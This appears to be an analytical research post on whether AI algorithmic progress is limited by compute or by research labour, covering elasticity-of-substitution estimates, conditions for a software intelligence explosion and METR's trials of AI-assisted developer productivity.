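Proportionality is a claim about the ratio of two growth rates, so a wrong date doesn't by itself refute it. Before 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year, so R&D compute would also have had to grow about tenfold a year for the ratio to hold. An increase in spending from $5 billion to $9 billion falls far short of that, even with cheaper chips, although spending may have sped up in 2026. The ratio has therefore probably changed already.

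One explanation is that reinforcement learning gave progress a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's early-2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI likewise thought post-training couldn't keep scaling rapidly for much more than a year, and expected developers to return to larger training runs. More than a year later, the reported doubling time hasn't lengthened. Larger runs may now be sustaining the growth, but outsiders can't verify this without good compute estimates for the latest models.

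Another explanation is the feedback loop that the model excludes. METR thinks AI research assistance probably caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. On that reading, part of the speed-up came from larger models, as a compute-driven account would predict.

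Measured time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. The two sets of tasks are very different, so the size of the gap means little. But if the slower growth is real, horizons on ordinary research work may have grown more in line with compute than the horizons METR measures.

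### What would count against proportionality

The best test would be a slowdown that hits several developers for reasons unrelated to their methods, such as a shortage of power. Suppose growth in R&D compute, measured in FLOP and including experiments, fell by half for two years. In the model, most of the adjustment takes months at current growth rates and about twice as long at half the growth, so two years would be long enough to see it. If the horizon had been doubling every 3.6 months, proportionality implies a doubling time of 7.2 months on the same tasks, or about 6.5 if the equation also includes researchers. A doubling time that stayed near four months would be strong evidence against proportionality.

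Defenders could reply that the model no longer applied because AI had started to automate research. They would need to say beforehand what evidence would show this, or no result could count against the claim.

If compute growth and AI progress both slowed, the result would be harder to interpret. If investors lost confidence in AI, developers would cut spending on chips, staff and data at the same time, and progress could slow by half without compute being the main reason. A chip shortage that left budgets for researchers and data intact would provide much better evidence of how compute affects progress.

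## Does algorithmic progress depend on researchers or on compute for experiments?

A chip shortage would reduce compute but not the number of researchers. Automated AI research would multiply research labour while the number of chips stayed about the same. Better algorithms would then let a developer run more AI researchers on its chips, who would find still better algorithms. Forecasters call the runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion.

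How much a million AI researchers would speed up progress depends heavily on what limits research now. If the limit is good ideas and the work of implementing them, the speedup would be enormous. If every idea needs a large experiment, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

### How much could extra researchers add?

The equation for algorithmic progress in the previous section had one input, the compute that researchers use for experiments. The fuller version has two:

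growth of A = constant × F(E, L)ˣ / Aᶻ

A is again the efficiency of the algorithms, E is compute for experiments, and L now stands for research labour, human or artificial. F combines E and L into one amount of research effort. The exponent x allows for duplicated work when many people do research at once. As before, z measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the returns to research are r = x/z. If research effort doubles and stays doubled, progress speeds up for a while and then falls back as ideas get harder to find. Algorithms end up 2ʳ times as efficient as they would otherwise have been.

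The elasticity of substitution, s, describes how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising developer raises compute per researcher when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The usual formula for F is

F = [weight × Eᵖ + (1 − weight) × Lᵖ]^(1/p), with p = 1 − 1/s

The table shows what happens to research effort if compute stays fixed and has a weight of two thirds. Today's effort equals 1.

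| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.30 | 3.2 | 170 |

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute makes little difference to a developer that doubles its staff, even across a range from 0.5 to 2.58, but it is one of the most important factors for a developer that suddenly has a thousand times as many AI researchers. If the elasticity is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The formula gives roughly that ceiling if compute has a weight of one half,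 but under eightfold if the weight is two thirds.

Whitfill and Wu work out when the loop would explode if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × (1 − compute's weight) > 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

They find the last condition fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

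One objection is that better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, so an explosion is possible even if they are complements. Whitfill accepted this in replies to readers, but pointed out that the objection fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better algorithms improve the experiments and those runs in the same proportion, so the same chips still support the same number of near-frontier experiments.

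### Staff and compute grew together

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated how fast OpenAI's inputs had grown since late 2022. According to Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If progress is steady, the returns to research are

r = growth of A / [weight × growth of E + (1 − weight) × growth of L]

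where growth is again the yearly change in the natural logarithm. The record doesn't determine the weight. We calculated r for three weights, assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year, and then the long-run rate of progress if compute stopped growing and AI multiplied research labour tenfold every year.

| Compute's weight | r | Future algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only compute matters) | 0.85 | None |
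| 0.67 | 0.95 | 2.1× |
| 0 (only labour matters) | 1.29 | 20× |

All three rows fit OpenAI's past equally well, just as stories A and B fitted the same history of capability.

Ho and Whitfill based their compute weight of 0.67 on compute's share of research costs. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which put compute's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, and including equity and a broader set of research costs, raised the share to about 75%, and they averaged the two figures. Cost shares give valid weights only if the developer minimises costs in a competitive market. In their compute-slowdown forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gave compute and labour the opposite weights. Using Ho and Whitfill's weights instead would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from about one year to two if compute stops growing and AI multiplies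 research labour tenfold a year.

Both inputs also respond to expected success, so a regression may credit staff and chips with progress that was coming anyway.

Ideas from outside the company are another problem. For example, language models use residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers instead, their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but with very wide uncertainty.

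### An impossibility result from 1978

A longer record wouldn't necessarily help. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, studied the same problem for labour and capital. As Oberfield and Raval (2014) summarise the result in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, the elasticity can't be identified from a time series of output, inputs and marginal products alone. (A marginal product is what one more unit of an input adds to output.)

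The obstacle is biased technical change, which makes firms want more of one input relative to another even if prices stay the same. For AI research,

growth of compute per researcher = s × growth of labour's price relative to compute + bias

Suppose labour becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per researcher rises 100-fold. If research methods have not come to need more compute, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, s, is 2. But s could also be 0.5, in which case cheaper compute would explain only a 3.2-fold rise, and methods that need more compute would explain the remaining factor of 32. Both accounts are plausible for AI, where researchers may use more compute because it is cheap or because the important questions now concern large models. AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips if s is 2, but a lack of compute would soon limit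 their progress if it is 0.5.

Economists often estimate the elasticity by assuming that the bias grows at a constant rate. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, object that nobody can test this assumption without already knowing the elasticity.

Price changes unrelated to technology provide a better way to estimate how easily one input can replace another. Oberfield and Raval used data on individual US factories and found an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 0.5 within a typical factory but 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The overall figure is higher because a rise in wages shifts business towards factories that use less labour. An AI company can also move resources between projects, so a study of single research teams might understate how easily the whole company could substitute labour for compute.

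### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using their data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. They estimated it once with compute as the input and once with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs.

| Sample or change | Observations | Elasticity, compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
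| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative values. So researchers can easily replace compute under one definition of the input but can't replace it at all under the other.

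An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and compute per researcher rises 380-fold. Together, these changes imply an elasticity of 2.58. Now suppose useful experiments must keep up with the largest training runs, which also grew 380-fold. Each experiment then costs 38 times as much, yet each researcher still runs the same number, so the elasticity is actually zero.

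The version that treats compute as the input assumes no bias, while the version that counts near-frontier experiments assumes that the need for compute grows as fast as the largest runs. The 1978 result implies that we can't determine from data on prices and inputs which assumption is right.

Whitfill and Wu point out that controlling for the size of training runs drastically changes the compute version's estimate, which shouldn't happen if that version is correct. But the data for the experiments version are worse. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every developer always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The experiments version's near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) is weak evidence for it, because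 training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

The compute version has problems too. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as similar, but changing the compute prices lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes researchers and compute weak complements instead of substitutes. In his replies, Whitfill agreed that if better algorithms make research compute more productive, compute has been getting cheaper faster than they assumed, and their estimate is wrong. He also agreed that bulk discounts and the difficulty of hiring quickly could bias the estimate. Many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. With so few observations and such different results, these estimates are compatible with almost any view of compute bottlenecks.

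### What if algorithms improve tenfold a year?

Many estimates of r assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. In Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress, Anson Ho credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with pointing out that this is probably too low. Ho now prefers tenfold and says the change should raise estimates of r several-fold. But in the formula above, with a compute weight of 0.67, r only about doubles, from 0.95 to 2.0, because it depends on the logarithm of the yearly rate.

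That takes r past the threshold of 1, but only if AI researchers can easily replace compute. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and fixed compute, we multiply r by 0.33, which gives 0.31 for threefold algorithmic progress a year and 0.66 for tenfold. The result exceeds 1 only if algorithms improved more than about 33-fold a year.

Scale-dependent innovations lower the estimate of r again, because part of the measured progress comes from larger training runs rather than research. Suppose half of the tenfold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from larger runs. Research would then account for only about 3.2-fold a year, and r would fall from 2.0 to 1.0. Ho knows of no model of the intelligence explosion that allows for this. He now thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, though he still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year.

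The tenfold rate may also apply only to recent years. Ho is unsure how fast algorithms improved before reasoning models, and combining a recent rate of progress with older growth in staff and compute would make the estimate of r too high.

Even the correct r for human researchers might not apply to millions of AI ones. With enough researchers, the standard equation predicts almost instant progress, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this limit. He thinks it has rarely been the main bottleneck. If so, we can learn little about it from past data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a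 model that separates making AI researchers cheaper from making them able to do more kinds of task, but leaves a full account of compute's roles to later work.

### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that theory and existing data can add little more to the answer, and that researchers should run experiments. They suggest measuring how much progress comes from data, which Patel and Han have since done for small models. They also propose testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones, and randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets to compare how much they innovate.

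The teams' compute budgets would probably have to differ by much more than a factor of two. Under the formula for F, if compute has a weight of two thirds, halving a team's compute would leave it with 60% of its research effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and 65% at 2.58, which would be very hard to tell apart. Cutting compute to a tenth would leave 14% or 32%, respectively. The trial would also need several budget levels, because a large loss from a single cut could mean either that compute has a high weight or that labour is a poor substitute for it. Even then, a short trial would miss slower adjustments, such as hiring people who are good at designing experiments that need little compute.

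Nobody seems to have published such a trial with human teams. There are some related results for AI agents:

- *MLS-Bench* (2026) let five agents decide how to divide a compute budget between experiments on language-model training. Most did worse than with a fixed set of runs, and only GPT-5.4, which used little of its budget, improved. This tests how well agents spend compute, not what more of it would achieve.
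- *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that runs that used more of their compute scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 when the agent and model were the same. But the agents chose how much to use, and one whose search is going well may simply carry on.
- *RSIGym* (2026) provides an environment in which researchers can change an agent's total budget and keep the rest of the set-up fixed, which is much closer to Ho and Whitfill's proposal.

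The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips, offers some evidence about the role of researchers. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes between May 2024 and April 2026. In July 2026, METR (2026) interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on compute. One said that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. METR estimates that a 1% improvement took very roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and that this hardly changed while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this means that ideas weren't getting harder to find, so r would be enormous. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

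Compute is unlikely to be a bottleneck when a full test takes two minutes, but at the frontier, finding out whether an idea works may take millions of dollars of training compute. Epoch AI's essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

### Does AI speed up technical work?

How much AI already adds to research labour is also uncertain. Early randomised trials found large gains for programmers. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), Peng and colleagues found a 55.8% increase in productivity on one small task, writing a web server. Cui and colleagues found that AI increased completed tasks by 26% in three field experiments with 4,867 developers.

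By contrast, METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. This result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns tools from February to June 2025.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task times by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new developers (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

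METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% on average. If the developer keeps half of the tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 17%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI,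 and got a 20% speed-up.

METR's newer trial of two Claude models avoided much of this problem because everyone had the same task and some version of AI. The 1.8-fold speed-up came from using a better model, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

Even a large speed-up in programming could have only a small effect on algorithmic progress. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The researcher then works 1.6 times as fast overall. If compute is fixed, with a weight of two thirds and an elasticity of substitution with labour of 1, research effort rises by only 17%. Because ideas get harder to find, this one-off gain brings future algorithms forward by less than two months. AI tools would have to keep improving to raise the growth rate permanently.

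Working faster also doesn't always mean producing more value. Some developers in METR's follow-up said they now chose tasks that suited AI, or that the quality of their work differed with and without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May. Counts of code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model increased merged lines of code eightfold, while its staff estimated a productivity gain of about fourfold, a figure Anthropic treats with caution. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier, but this doesn't measure how much OpenAI's algorithms improved.

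Contributors to the speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and they usually wrote the code quickly once they had a good one. Faster coding would have helped them test more ideas, but not necessarily better ones.

METR also ran AI agents on the same problem, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. METR estimates that spending the same money on human contributors would have produced about a 4% improvement. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup used them inefficiently. The contest's maintainer would have accepted most of the agents' ideas, but described the changes as mostly fiddling with settings.

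The effect on progress could also be larger than task times suggest. Participants in METR's trial of the two Claude models made training code run faster. This frees up chips for more experiments, so extra engineering labour partly replaces compute. METR says a trial comparing people with and without AI on an optimisation problem, counting the cost of labour, AI and experiments, would be very informative but difficult to organise.
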